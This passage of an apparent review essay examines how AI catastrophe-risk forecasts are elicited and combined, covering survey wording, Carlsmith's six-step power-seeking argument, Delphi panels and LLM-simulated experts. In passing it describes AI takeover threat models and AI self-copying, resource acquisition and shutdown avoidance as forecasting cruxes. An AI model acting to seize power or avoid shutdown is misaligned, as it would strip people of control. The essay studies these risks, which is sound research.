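|---|---|---|
| Probability by 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| Probability by 2100 | 70% | 60% |
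| Year when the probability reaches 50% | 2050 | 2050 |
| Year when the probability reaches 90% | 2100 | 2075 |

The AI researchers' estimate for 2100 is therefore 70% or 90%, depending on the framing, and the public's is 60% or at least 90%. Dreksler and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and found no significant difference between the framings in the median forecasts (p = 0.88). The framings conflict mostly for distant dates, and the questionnaire probably caused much of this. People who had to name years could not answer "never", but when the public was asked separately, the median probability given to "never" was 25%. Someone who gives "never" a 25% chance cannot coherently name a year by which the probability reaches 90%.

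### Different wordings of the extinction question

In 2023, AI Impacts randomly assigned each respondent one of three versions of a question about extinction. Everyone also estimated the chance that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be "extremely bad".

| Outcome | Median |
|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% |
| They do so within the next 100 years | 5% |
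| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 10% |
| The long-run effect is extremely bad (e.g. human extinction) | 5% |

Giving 5% to both of the first two outcomes is coherent, although it puts all of the risk in the next hundred years. The 10% is odd, as the opening section noted, because the narrower event has a higher median than the broader one.

Medians for exclusive outcomes need not sum to 100%. In the 2016 survey, the medians for five possible long-run effects of AI, from extremely good to extremely bad, summed to 80%. But using medians doesn't explain why the narrower event got a higher median than the broader one. If everyone would give the narrower event no more than the broader one, its median could be higher only by chance, depending on who saw which question. Some people must have read the questions differently, or would have contradicted themselves if they had answered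 both without comparing them.

Round numbers make the conflict look larger than it is. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. When most people choose figures such as 5% and 10%, the median jumps from 5% to 10% once more than half of respondents answer 10% or higher. The change in wording may therefore have affected only about one respondent in ten.

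The format of the answer can have a much larger effect. AI Impacts discusses an experiment by Ezra Karger and colleagues in which some participants saw examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of the chance of extinction were nearly a million times lower than the other participants'.

AI Impacts replies that this result has appeared only once, and that someone who meant 0.0001% would have rounded it to 0% or 1%, not 5%. It adds that AI researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give similar or slightly higher estimates. These are good reasons to doubt that people who answered 5% meant 0.0001%. They are less convincing if many people have no stable estimate and form one from the examples and answer format they are shown.

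Two groups can answer nearly the same question differently without either being incoherent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) put AI Impacts' general question to 89 people attending a talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before the talk, their median answer was in the 40–60% range, and their mean was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% for the AI researchers in 2023. People who choose to attend such a talk are probably more worried than most. They also had to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, so they could coherently give a lower estimate without that assumption.

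### Why naming more causes raises the total

Support theory, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler published in 1994, offers an explanation for many conflicts between broad and detailed questions. It says that people judge descriptions of events instead of the events themselves. Each description has a level of *support*, the strength of the evidence that it brings to mind. If s(A) is the support for A and s(B) the support for the alternative, then

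judged probability of A = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

Suppose that for an expert, "AI causes a catastrophe" has a support of 1 and "AI causes no catastrophe" has a support of 9. The expert will give a catastrophe a probability of 1 / (1 + 9) = 10%. If the questionnaire instead asks separately about catastrophes from AI-designed pathogens, from cyberattacks and from any other AI cause, the expert will think of possibilities that the general question did not bring to mind, so each cause might have a support of 0.6. If the support for "no catastrophe" is still 9, the expert gives each cause 0.6 / 9.6 = 6.25%, and the three add up to almost 19%.

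Listing the causes within a single question usually has a smaller effect than asking about each cause separately. Support for "a catastrophe from pathogens, cyberattacks or any other AI cause" might be 1.5, which gives a probability of 14%. Under the theory, this support is at least as great as the support for the general description, but no greater than the sum of the supports for the separate causes.

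The same unpacking effect made the intelligence analysts' probabilities for four tribes add up to 166%. It may also help explain why the median was higher for AI Impacts' question about losing control than for the general question, which doesn't name a way for things to go wrong.

We can't tell from the theory which answer is more accurate. An expert who forgets about pathogens when answering a general question may underestimate the risk, and a list that includes them would then help. But an expert who already had them in mind might count them twice. A question that instead listed the ways to avoid a catastrophe, such as better safety methods, slower progress or government intervention, should lower the estimate.

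### Twenty-four risks in five years

The MIT study mentioned in the opening section divided AI risk into 24 parts, so it is a natural place to look for unpacking. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) recruited 272 experts from 37 countries for a three-round Delphi study, held in September, October and November 2025. For each risk they knew about, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. This format made each expert's numbers for a single risk add up to 100%, but it did not constrain how the estimates for different risks fit together.

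The table lists the five risks with the highest average severity if organisations and governments carry on as they are. All five are among the 18 that the average expert gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophe.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities in AI systems | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
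| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

With "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce the risks, the estimates for dangerous capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks both fell to 12%. The estimates for all 24 risks were still at least 5%.

Saeri and colleagues don't report how far the estimates moved between rounds, so the study can't show whether the feedback informed the experts or only pushed them towards agreement. They do report that experts still disagreed sharply at the end about the probability of catastrophic outcomes. The questionnaire also pre-filled each expert's earlier answers. This may have reduced the pressure to move towards the panel, but an unchanged answer might also reflect a lack of effort. The data are public, so other researchers could measure the changes.

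### What the 24 estimates imply together

Saeri and colleagues warn against concluding that a catastrophe is almost certain from estimates that 18 risks each have a 10% chance of catastrophe. They did not ask for the chance of at least one catastrophe, and they think catastrophic outcomes are probably correlated.

The rules of probability allow a very wide range. At least one catastrophe must be at least as likely as the likeliest one, so the chance is at least 21.5%. If the risks were independent, the chance of avoiding all 18 would be the product of the chances of avoiding each. Using the five figures in the table and 10% for the other 13 risks gives

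1 − 0.785 × 0.790 × 0.820 × 0.834 × 0.872 × 0.9¹³ = 0.91,

so the chance of at least one would be about 91% or more. It could even be 100%, because the 18 probabilities add up to about 220%.

Adding the risks' probabilities gives the expected number that turn catastrophic, whether or not the risks are independent. Here that number is at least 2.2. Dividing it by the probability of at least one catastrophe gives the average number that would occur if any did.

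| Chance of at least one catastrophe | Average number of risks that turn catastrophic, if any do |
|---|---|
| 21.5% | 10.2 |
| 50% | 4.4 |
| 91% (independent risks) | 2.4 |
| 100% | 2.2 |

The lowest figure is therefore coherent, but it requires an unusual view of the future. An expert would have to believe there is nearly a four-in-five chance that none of the 18 risks turns catastrophic within five years, and that if any does, more than half will. An expert who finds that implausible has to accept a higher overall chance of catastrophe or lower some of the individual estimates.

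The view is less strange given that the categories overlap. Saeri and colleagues note that an AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon could count under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". One disaster might therefore count as several. Their supplement describes the categories as designed to be mutually exclusive, but that applies to how risks are classified. A single event can still involve a dangerous capability, a race between companies and a failure of government.

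It is also possible that nobody on the panel holds all of these views. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, and the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. Even if every expert is coherent, the average estimates don't have to be unless the same people rated every risk. Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may be especially worried about their own field, which would raise many of the estimates without any expert being incoherent.

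Experts could also interpret the definition of catastrophe differently. It includes financial losses of more than $100 billion, and some experts apparently added up losses across the whole economy. One wrote that it would be hard to keep the cost of AI discrimination below $20 billion a year with pragmatic measures, which would come to $100 billion over five years. Another asked whether to count all harm involving AI or only the harm that wouldn't have happened without it.

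Unpacking could have raised the estimates too, but the study can't show whether it did. Testing this would require a second group of experts to estimate the chance of any AI catastrophe from a single question with the same definition.

### Do the forecasting panel's estimates fit together?

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel comes closer to providing the numbers needed for a test. In its survey of May and June 2026, experts estimated the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe (the death of a tenth of humanity) if AI progress is slow and if it is rapid. The table compares their median estimates with the overall estimates quoted earlier.

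| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Overall | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% |

The overall estimate has to lie between the lowest and highest conditional estimates, and it does if risk rises with the speed of progress. If slow and rapid progress were the only possibilities, the 2030 estimates would imply a (0.3 − 0.08) / (1 − 0.08) = 24% chance of rapid progress, and the 2050 estimates would imply a (2 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 25% chance. These are surprisingly close for figures based on medians, which don't have to obey the law of total probability.

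But there is also a middle scenario, and the panel was asked only indirectly how likely each scenario is. In 2025 the institute asked what share of panellists would later say that progress by 2030 had most closely matched each scenario. The average expert answered 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow, which leaves 49% for the middle. If these were probabilities, the risk of catastrophe in the middle scenario would have to be about 0.1% by 2030 and 1.2% by 2050 for the estimates to be coherent, barely higher than with slow progress. That is possible, but a little odd given that rapid progress raises the 2030 risk more than twelvefold.

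The expected share of votes is a poor substitute for a probability. An expert might give rapid progress only a 5% chance, but expect 85% of panellists to say it had happened if it did and 20% to say so even if it didn't. That expert would answer 23% (0.05 × 85% + 0.95 × 20%). The Forecasting Research Institute originally presented the results as probabilities and corrected its report after critics objected. In spring 2026, it also asked when the rapid scenario would arrive, which is closer to what the calculation requires.

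The estimates look more coherent when AI is compared with other causes of catastrophe. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert gave a 10% chance that AI causes a catastrophe by 2100 and a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause, which leaves 5% for other causes. Assuming slow progress, the median for AI was 2%, and the typical expert attributed about 30% of all catastrophic risk to AI. These figures suggest a total of about 7%, which again leaves about 5% for other causes. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated AI's share of the risk for each person before taking the median. This is a better check than comparing medians because each share uses numbers from one person.

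The panel's estimates fit less well with those of Saeri and colleagues. The median expert gave the smaller disaster mentioned earlier (at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage) a 62% chance by 2050 and, if it happened, a 25% chance that it would happen by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about 16% by 2031. The MIT estimates imply at least a 21.5% chance of something that sounds far worse by late 2030. Some events that meet the MIT definition might not count as the smaller disaster, because that definition also covers a collapse of democratic norms and perhaps losses spread over many incidents. Still, the comparison is a reason to doubt that most of the MIT experts were thinking of a million deaths.

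### What an adjustment could repair

An adjustment makes sense when the events are clearly defined and the rule connecting them is beyond dispute. If the panel's experts gave probabilities for all three scenarios, the risk in each one, and an overall risk, the institute could check each person's answers and adjust any inconsistent ones to the nearest consistent values. For experts who agreed on the definitions, this would only correct an arithmetic mistake.

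The forecasts for tasks and occupations might not actually conflict. For 2047, least-squares projection would replace the 50% for tasks and the lower figure for occupations with their midpoint, somewhere between 30% and 50%. This assumes that respondents saw a job as only a set of tasks. If some thought a job also required something else, such as taking responsibility for the result, their two answers were compatible and the midpoint would distort both. AI Impacts could find out by showing some people both questions and asking those who give different dates to explain why.

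The same goes for the extinction questions. Projecting the 5% and the 10% would give 7.5% for both, which assumes that the answers to the broader and narrower questions are equally wrong. If people didn't think of loss of control when answering the broader question, it would be better to mention it in the question and ask them again.

Answers given as percentages and as "1 in X" differ too much for any calculation to reconcile them. If one format produces 5% and the other a figure a million times smaller, the arithmetic average is 2.5% and the geometric average is 0.005%. Both averages are coherent, but the first is 500 times the second. Respondents should see their answer in both formats before they confirm it.

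The published averages for the 24 risks break no coherence rule, so there is nothing to adjust. The study needs another question: how likely is at least one of these catastrophes by 2030, and if one happens, how many of the other risks would also become catastrophic?

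## Does building a catastrophe estimate from smaller steps make it better?

Building an estimate from smaller steps can make it better, but not because it makes the numbers coherent. In experiments, splitting a question into parts greatly improved people's estimates of large quantities they knew little about, but often worsened their estimates of smaller ones. Nobody can run that experiment on AI catastrophe. The clearest benefit there so far is that people can see which steps they disagree about.

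The arithmetic uses the chain rule. For three steps,

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

An expert can enter any three percentages on the right and their product will always be coherent with them, so the final estimate passes the coherence check however little the expert knows. A contradiction can appear only if the expert also estimates the final event directly. The invented expert's direct estimate of 12%, for example, contradicted the 5.2% implied by their other answers.

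### Carlsmith's six steps

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) estimates the chance that humanity permanently loses control to AI by 2070. The argument concerns systems that make plans, understand how power works, and outperform the best humans at tasks such as scientific research or military strategy. Each probability in the table assumes the earlier steps have come true.

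| Step | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that will | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
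| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5% and called it highly unstable. His central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he was thinking about. Entering low or high values for every step gave totals from 1% to 40%. In May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the steps.

Small changes are enough to produce that revision. Raising each of the first five steps by 15% of its value gives 74.75%, 92%, 46%, 74.75% and 46%. This doubles the total from about 5% to 10.3%, because 1.15⁵ is 2.01. Yet few people could justify choosing 40% over 46% for any of these steps. If the five errors were independent instead of all in the same direction, with a typical size of 15%, they would partly cancel, and the product of the five steps would typically be off by about 37%.

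Carlsmith also tried a version with three steps, to which he gave probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, for a total of 4.6%. This version doesn't require strong incentives, so it covers every case in the six-step version and some others. Its total should therefore be at least as high as the six-step version's 5.1%. Rounding the steps to the nearest 5% easily explains the shortfall of half a percentage point. But the near agreement between the versions isn't much support for the estimate, because he had tried to make them consistent.

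### When splitting a question helps

In *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975) randomly assigned 151 people to answer questions either directly or in parts. One question was how many packs of Polaroid film Americans used in a year. People who worked through the parts made better estimates, especially on questions they knew little about.

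Later work found that the benefit depends heavily on the question. In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) had 280 people estimate ten quantities, either directly or by estimating several parts and multiplying them. The table gives the typical factor by which estimates missed the true figure, so 1 is perfect and 10 means ten times too high or too low.

| Quantity (US unless stated) | Direct estimate | Estimate from parts |
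|---|---|---|
| Car accidents per year | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| Bushels of wheat the world produces per year | 45.7 | 6.9 |
| Area in square miles | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 20.0 | 15.9 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| Bank failures in a year | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Argentine immigrants per year | 4.9 | 46.8 |
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin in inches | 1.8 | 1.4 |
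| Number of presidents | 1.2 | 1.4 |

The first six true figures are in the millions or billions, and estimating by parts improved accuracy on five of them. The other four are about 4,000 or less, and estimating by parts reduced accuracy on three. Chance could explain half of the ten differences, but not the largest gains or losses.

MacGregor and Armstrong name three conditions for breaking an estimate into parts: the quantity should be hard to estimate, the parts should be easier, and the errors in the parts shouldn't tend to go in the same direction. If two parts are each 20% too high, their product is 44% too high. The question about Argentine immigrants didn't meet the second and third conditions, since people disagreed about each part as much as they did about the total.

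The second and third conditions can be made precise. Suppose errors average zero on a logarithmic scale. Let D be the typical error of a direct estimate on that scale, s the typical error of each of n steps, and r the correlation between the steps' errors. Multiplying the steps is then more accurate if

n × s² × (1 + (n − 1) × r) < D².

If direct estimates are typically off by a factor of ten, multiplying estimates for six steps gives a more accurate result as long as each step is typically off by less than a factor of 2.6 and the errors are independent. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, each step has to be typically off by less than a factor of about 1.65.

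Some of the steps leading to an AI catastrophe are almost as hard to estimate as the catastrophe itself. Experts can use recent progress to judge when very capable systems will be feasible, but they have much less evidence for judging whether a trillion-dollar disaster would escalate until humans lost all power. Someone who overrates AI's abilities will probably overestimate the likelihood of several steps at once.

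The experiments also differ from these estimates in that people can overestimate the number of car accidents by any factor, but a probability can't exceed 100%. Each extra step in these estimates therefore lowers the product or leaves it unchanged.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that people can make almost anything look improbable by dividing it into enough stages. His main example is Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages and gave Trump a 50% chance of passing each, which multiplies to 1.6%. After Trump had passed four, the same figures implied a 25% chance that he would pass the last two, but prediction markets gave him a 74% chance.

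Yudkowsky describes three mistakes behind such results. People estimate later stages without fully imagining that the earlier ones have happened. They overlook other routes to the same outcome. They also prefer middling probabilities, so they might assign 80% to a stage when they should assign 98%.

The first mistake can make an estimate much too low. Suppose an expert thinks AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control. If it is hard, each of three steps towards a catastrophe has a 90% chance, and if it is easy, each has a 10% chance. Averaged over both cases, each step has a 50% chance, and multiplying these gives 12.5%. But if the first step happens, AI is probably hard to control, so the second step's chance rises to 82%. If both happen, the third's rises to 89%. The correct product is 0.50 × 0.82 × 0.89 = 36.5%, nearly three times as high.

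No coherence check on the three entries would catch this, because 50%, 50% and 50% are a coherent set of conditional probabilities, even though they don't match this expert's beliefs.

The Trump forecast is weak evidence that the mistakes are common, since it is a single case that became famous because the result was surprising. Yudkowsky accepts that a low initial probability might not have been crazy. He also criticized Jeff Kaufman for using a long chain of steps to estimate the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that his probabilities were already conditional on the earlier steps. One reader still doubted that anyone could properly adjust about 30 probabilities for the success of all the earlier steps. Another recalled top forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting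 tournament, using such chains all the time.

Carlsmith anticipated the objection and agrees that his six steps leave out some routes to catastrophe. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. But he points out that some outcomes require many things to happen, and that these requirements still apply even though a direct estimate can leave them unstated.

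This is a good defence of using steps, but it doesn't show that the 5% is free of the bias. Suppose that avoiding catastrophe requires six things to go right, and a cautious expert gives each an 80% chance. The chance of survival is then 26%, and the chance of catastrophe is 74%. The same preference for middling numbers therefore produces a low risk estimate if the chain ends in catastrophe and a high one if it ends in survival. Carlsmith reworded his argument in terms of avoiding catastrophe and got a 95% chance of avoiding it, but that version lists ways the original chain could fail, any one of which would prevent catastrophe. It doesn't test a chain in which safety requires many things to go right.

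Listing separate routes to a catastrophe can also push the estimate up. Ten independent routes with a 2% chance each combine to an 18% chance of catastrophe, and the unpacking effect suggests that people will assign some probability to any route listed in a questionnaire.

### Where the reviewers disagreed

Twelve people published reviews of Carlsmith's report with their own probabilities, and the forecasting company Good Judgment later asked 21 superforecasters about the same steps. The reviewers' overall estimates ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%. Nine of them gave a probability for every step.

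| Step | Carlsmith | Nine reviewers (median) | Superforecasters (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible by 2070 | 65% | 65% | 80% |
| Strong incentives | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| Safe systems much harder to build | 40% | 65% | 58% |
| Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 63% | 25% |
| Humanity disempowered | 40% | 50% | 5% |
| Existential catastrophe | 95% | 90% | 40% |
| Product of the figures above | 5.1% | 9.6% | 0.2% |
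| Overall estimate | 5% | 3.5% | 1% |

The product of a group's median estimates for each step needn't equal its median overall estimate. Multiplying the reviewers' medians gives almost three times their median overall estimate, while multiplying the superforecasters' gives a fifth of theirs. A panel that publishes only the median for each step can therefore make its members' overall estimates look higher or lower than they are.

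The table also shows that the superforecasters and Carlsmith disagree mostly about the last three steps. The superforecasters' combined probability for the first three steps was twice Carlsmith's (42% against 21%), but for the last three it was about a fiftieth of his (0.5% against 25%). Arguing about when powerful AI will arrive would therefore do little to bring their estimates together. The last step is also partly a question of values, because it depends on how bad a future without human control would be.

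One reviewer's estimate of 0.00002% depends almost entirely on two steps, 0.1% for the difficulty of building safe systems and 0.5% for disempowerment. Replacing both with 40% would raise the estimate to about 0.7%, more than 30,000 times as high.

These reviews are less useful for learning whether breaking an estimate into steps lowers it. Eight of the nine reviewers with complete answers gave an overall estimate equal to the product of their steps, allowing for rounding. Most of them presumably multiplied the steps to get it, so the two figures aren't independent. The ninth gave 65% overall, although their steps multiply to 44%, and mentioned the multiple-stage fallacy as a concern. Another reviewer with the same concern cut the argument to three steps of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. These were the two highest estimates, but both reviewers also rated most of the steps as very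 likely, so the format can't explain most of the gap between their estimates and the others.

Good Judgment asked the superforecasters in its survey whether the product of their step estimates differed from the number they would have given directly. A better test would be to randomly assign experts to estimate either the steps or the final event. Using questions that resolve within a year or two would also show which format was more accurate.

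### Risk models filled in by panels

Some researchers now use decomposition to estimate damage instead of the chance of a single catastrophe. Murray and colleagues use the IDEA protocol and multiply the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. In an invented example, 10 groups that each make 200 attempts a year, with a 1% success rate and $500,000 of damage per success, would cause $10 million of damage a year. If AI raised each of the four factors by 50%, the total would be about 5.1 times as high (1.5⁴).

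Experts first consider a baseline without AI, then estimate how each factor would change if AI could solve tasks of a given difficulty. They give a most likely value and a range for each estimate. A Monte Carlo simulation then repeatedly draws random values from one expert's ranges and multiplies them. Pooling the results gives a distribution of annual damage. The simulation runs each expert's figures separately, so someone who is pessimistic about every factor also has a pessimistic total.

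Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine such models in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. For one of them, nine cybersecurity experts each estimated ten quantities at five levels of AI ability, then revised their 50 estimates after a discussion. This was a heavy workload, and the experts left 13% of the fields for explaining their estimates blank. They agreed much more on probabilities than on unbounded quantities such as the number of attackers, and disagreed more as the assumed AI became more capable.

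For the other eight models, the researchers used language models to estimate AI's effect, and one expert checked for implausible values. In seven of the nine models, the AI systems of the time increased expected damage. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions yet.

Long models also make it harder to justify a confident claim about the total, because such a claim requires extreme confidence in every part. Twenty independent claims that are each 99% certain are only 82% certain together. Murray and colleagues accept that this partly applies to their method, but argue that ranges and simulation still allow confident conclusions. That seems too hopeful, because the simulation carries the experts' stated uncertainty through the multiplication but can't reveal that their ranges are too narrow or that the model omits an important kind of attack. If a model predicts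 a tenfold rise in annual damage and none appears, its authors will know to look for such mistakes, but no one can yet check a prediction about a catastrophe in 2070 this way.

### Language models as the panel

Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, replaced the human panel with five experts simulated by one language model, including a threat analyst and a malware researcher. Another instance of the model summarised their answers between rounds.

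To test accuracy, Lorenz and Fritz removed one AI agent's success rate from a table of cybersecurity test results and had the panel estimate it from the rest. Across three sets of tests, the estimates of GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 correlated with the true rates at 0.91 to 0.98. They were off by about 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the other agents' average success rate. When the researchers hid the names of the agents and tests, most of this accuracy disappeared.

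These results are impressive, but the task was fairly easy because the missing number usually lay among similar numbers in the table. On one set of tests, the largest deviation came when the missing agent was better than all the others, which is closer to forecasting more capable AI. The panels also answered only once, so this test isn't evidence that Delphi feedback improves their accuracy.

Lorenz and Fritz then repeated the human panel's cyberattack study. The simulated panels came close to the human medians on probabilities but not always on quantities. At the highest level of AI ability, the medians were:

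| | Baseline | Humans | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |
| Product | 2,000 | 12,000 | 8,370 | 157,500 |

Claude's figures are 6.5 and 2.9 times GPT's, so their product is 19 times as high, before either panel has estimated success or damage.

The most instructive gap was in the size of ransom payments. According to the experts' worksheet, 30% of victims paid a ransom, and the average payment was $550,000. The question was about the average ransom across all successful attacks, but the human experts estimated it only for victims who pay, starting from $550,000. Four of the five simulated experts in each panel started from 0.30 × $550,000 = $165,000. When the researchers specified that the question covered only victims who pay, every simulated expert started within 6% of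 $550,000.

Both readings are coherent, but only one fits the rest of a given model. If the model also multiplies by the 30% of victims who pay, entering $165,000 counts that percentage twice and lowers the expected ransom per attack to $49,500. If the model doesn't, entering $550,000 makes the expected ransom more than three times too high. The multiplication is correct in every case, so a reader has to look for the mistake in the written reasons. In Claude's panel, the written reasons didn't reveal it either, and Lorenz and Fritz found the cause in Claude's longer reasoning traces.

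Feedback made that panel's answers worse. The one simulated expert who had used the intended reading first answered $575,000, then saw that the panel's mean was $254,000 and lowered the answer to $275,000 because it was an outlier. In GPT's panel, the only expert who used that reading kept the higher figure and explained that the others had probably mixed the size of a payment with its probability.

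Simulated experts also share most of their errors. In the first round, different characters played by the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points per task, and the same character played by different models differed by 4.8. After feedback, the difference between characters fell to 0.5 points and the difference between models to 4.4. Five characters played by one model are therefore closer to one expert answering five times than to five experts. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty by the first-round spread and by the disagreement between models.

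## What happened when AI risk forecasters argued and revised, and who proved accurate?

Experts and superforecasters argued about AI risk for four months in 2022. At the end, the experts still thought extinction about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. On the questions that have resolved since, the two groups were about equally accurate overall. Both underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more, so making them agree could not have removed that error. The results don't show which group's extinction estimate is closer to the truth.

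### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats and related subjects. Everyone first made forecasts alone, then worked in separate teams of superforecasters and experts. Next, the organisers combined these into mixed teams, and finally each team saw the other teams' forecasts. Participants could revise their numbers at each stage and had to explain them in writing.

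Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described how participants were paid in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Teammates voted on who had given the most useful comments and explanations, and the winners received cash. The organisers also set money aside for accurate answers to questions that would resolve by 2024 or 2030. Because participants would not wait until 2100 for a bonus, the organisers rewarded them on the longest-range questions for predicting what other participants would say.

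The table gives the median chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100.

| | First forecast | Final forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 6% | 3% |
| Superforecasters | 0.5% | 0.38% |
| Difference in percentage points | 5.5 | 2.6 |
| Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' | 12 | 8 |

The difference in percentage points halved, but the ratio fell only from 12 to 8. The ratio matters more to someone who multiplies the probability by the cost of extinction to decide how much to spend on prevention. The difference shrank only because the experts moved towards the superforecasters, who themselves moved further from the experts.

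Karger puts little weight even on the experts' change, because news about AI safety during those months might have caused it. The change is even harder to interpret because 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active.

The tournament was a weak test of what argument can achieve. Karger followed the exchanges as they happened and thought some were excellent and others were like "two 10-year-olds arguing about something they didn't really understand". Some experts based their forecasts on a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, and superforecasters replied that one philosopher's opinion was not evidence. A participant later recalled that feedback often took more than a week to arrive, and by then they had forgotten the question.

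### Twenty-two people with more time

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with fewer people and a single topic. It recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks of reading, online discussion and video calls, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. The institute reports that the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants said the arguments they heard were not what changed their estimates.

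The participants also looked for cruxes, or questions whose answers would change their minds. Most of these would resolve by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The sceptics gave this about a 1% chance. If it happened, they would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%.

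A sceptic who expects to learn so little from the question can't expect it to end the disagreement. The sceptic considers a negative answer 99% likely, and if the 0.1% estimate is coherent, that answer can lower it only to about 0.09%.

The institute calculated that resolving one of the strongest cruxes would close about 1.2 percentage points of the 22.7-point gap between the median pair of participants. Popular topics such as AI's near-term economic effects were weak cruxes. The institute notes that small effects are partly to be expected, because people who knew of a single question that would settle most of their disagreement would probably disagree less already.

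The two sides agreed much more about the distant future. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in over 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields by 2100. The worried group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, to a set of bad outcomes occurring within the next thousand years. These included extinction, a large fall in population and very low human wellbeing.

Karger concludes that much of the disagreement is about timing. But the thousand-year question covered milder outcomes than the question about 2100, as well as a longer period. If the sceptics' 30% were spread evenly over the thousand years, about 2.3 percentage points would fall before 2100, about 19 times their 0.12%. To be coherent, a sceptic with both estimates must expect most of the danger to come later or to fall short of an existential catastrophe. The sceptics' median date for AI to displace humans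 as the main force shaping the future was 2450, compared with 2045 for the worried group, which gives some support to the timing explanation.

### Did the sides know different things?

If one side lacked information, discussion should have helped. The tournament's experts and superforecasters gave almost identical estimates, about 0.004%, for extinction by 2100 from natural causes such as asteroids, where both groups could consult the same historical record. This agreement makes it unlikely that the experts were just worse at handling small probabilities.

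Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with AI safety research. Field surveyed 111 people with machine learning experience, most of them academics, and asked how well they knew the term "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as self-preservation. Only 21% knew the term at least fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name.

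People who knew the field's terms tended to be more worried. Of those familiar with "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising systems more capable than people), 15% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others.

The survey is weak evidence that ignorance causes scepticism. Respondents who knew about instrumental convergence were less likely to think the risks are overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. About ten respondents were safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge, and they could have produced much of the correlation. Also, worrying about the risks probably leads people to read about safety.

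Field randomly assigned respondents to read one of four short texts, including a warning by the AI researcher Stuart Russell and a news article that didn't mention extinction. None of the texts clearly changed people's views. But only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, or about 22 per text, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect.

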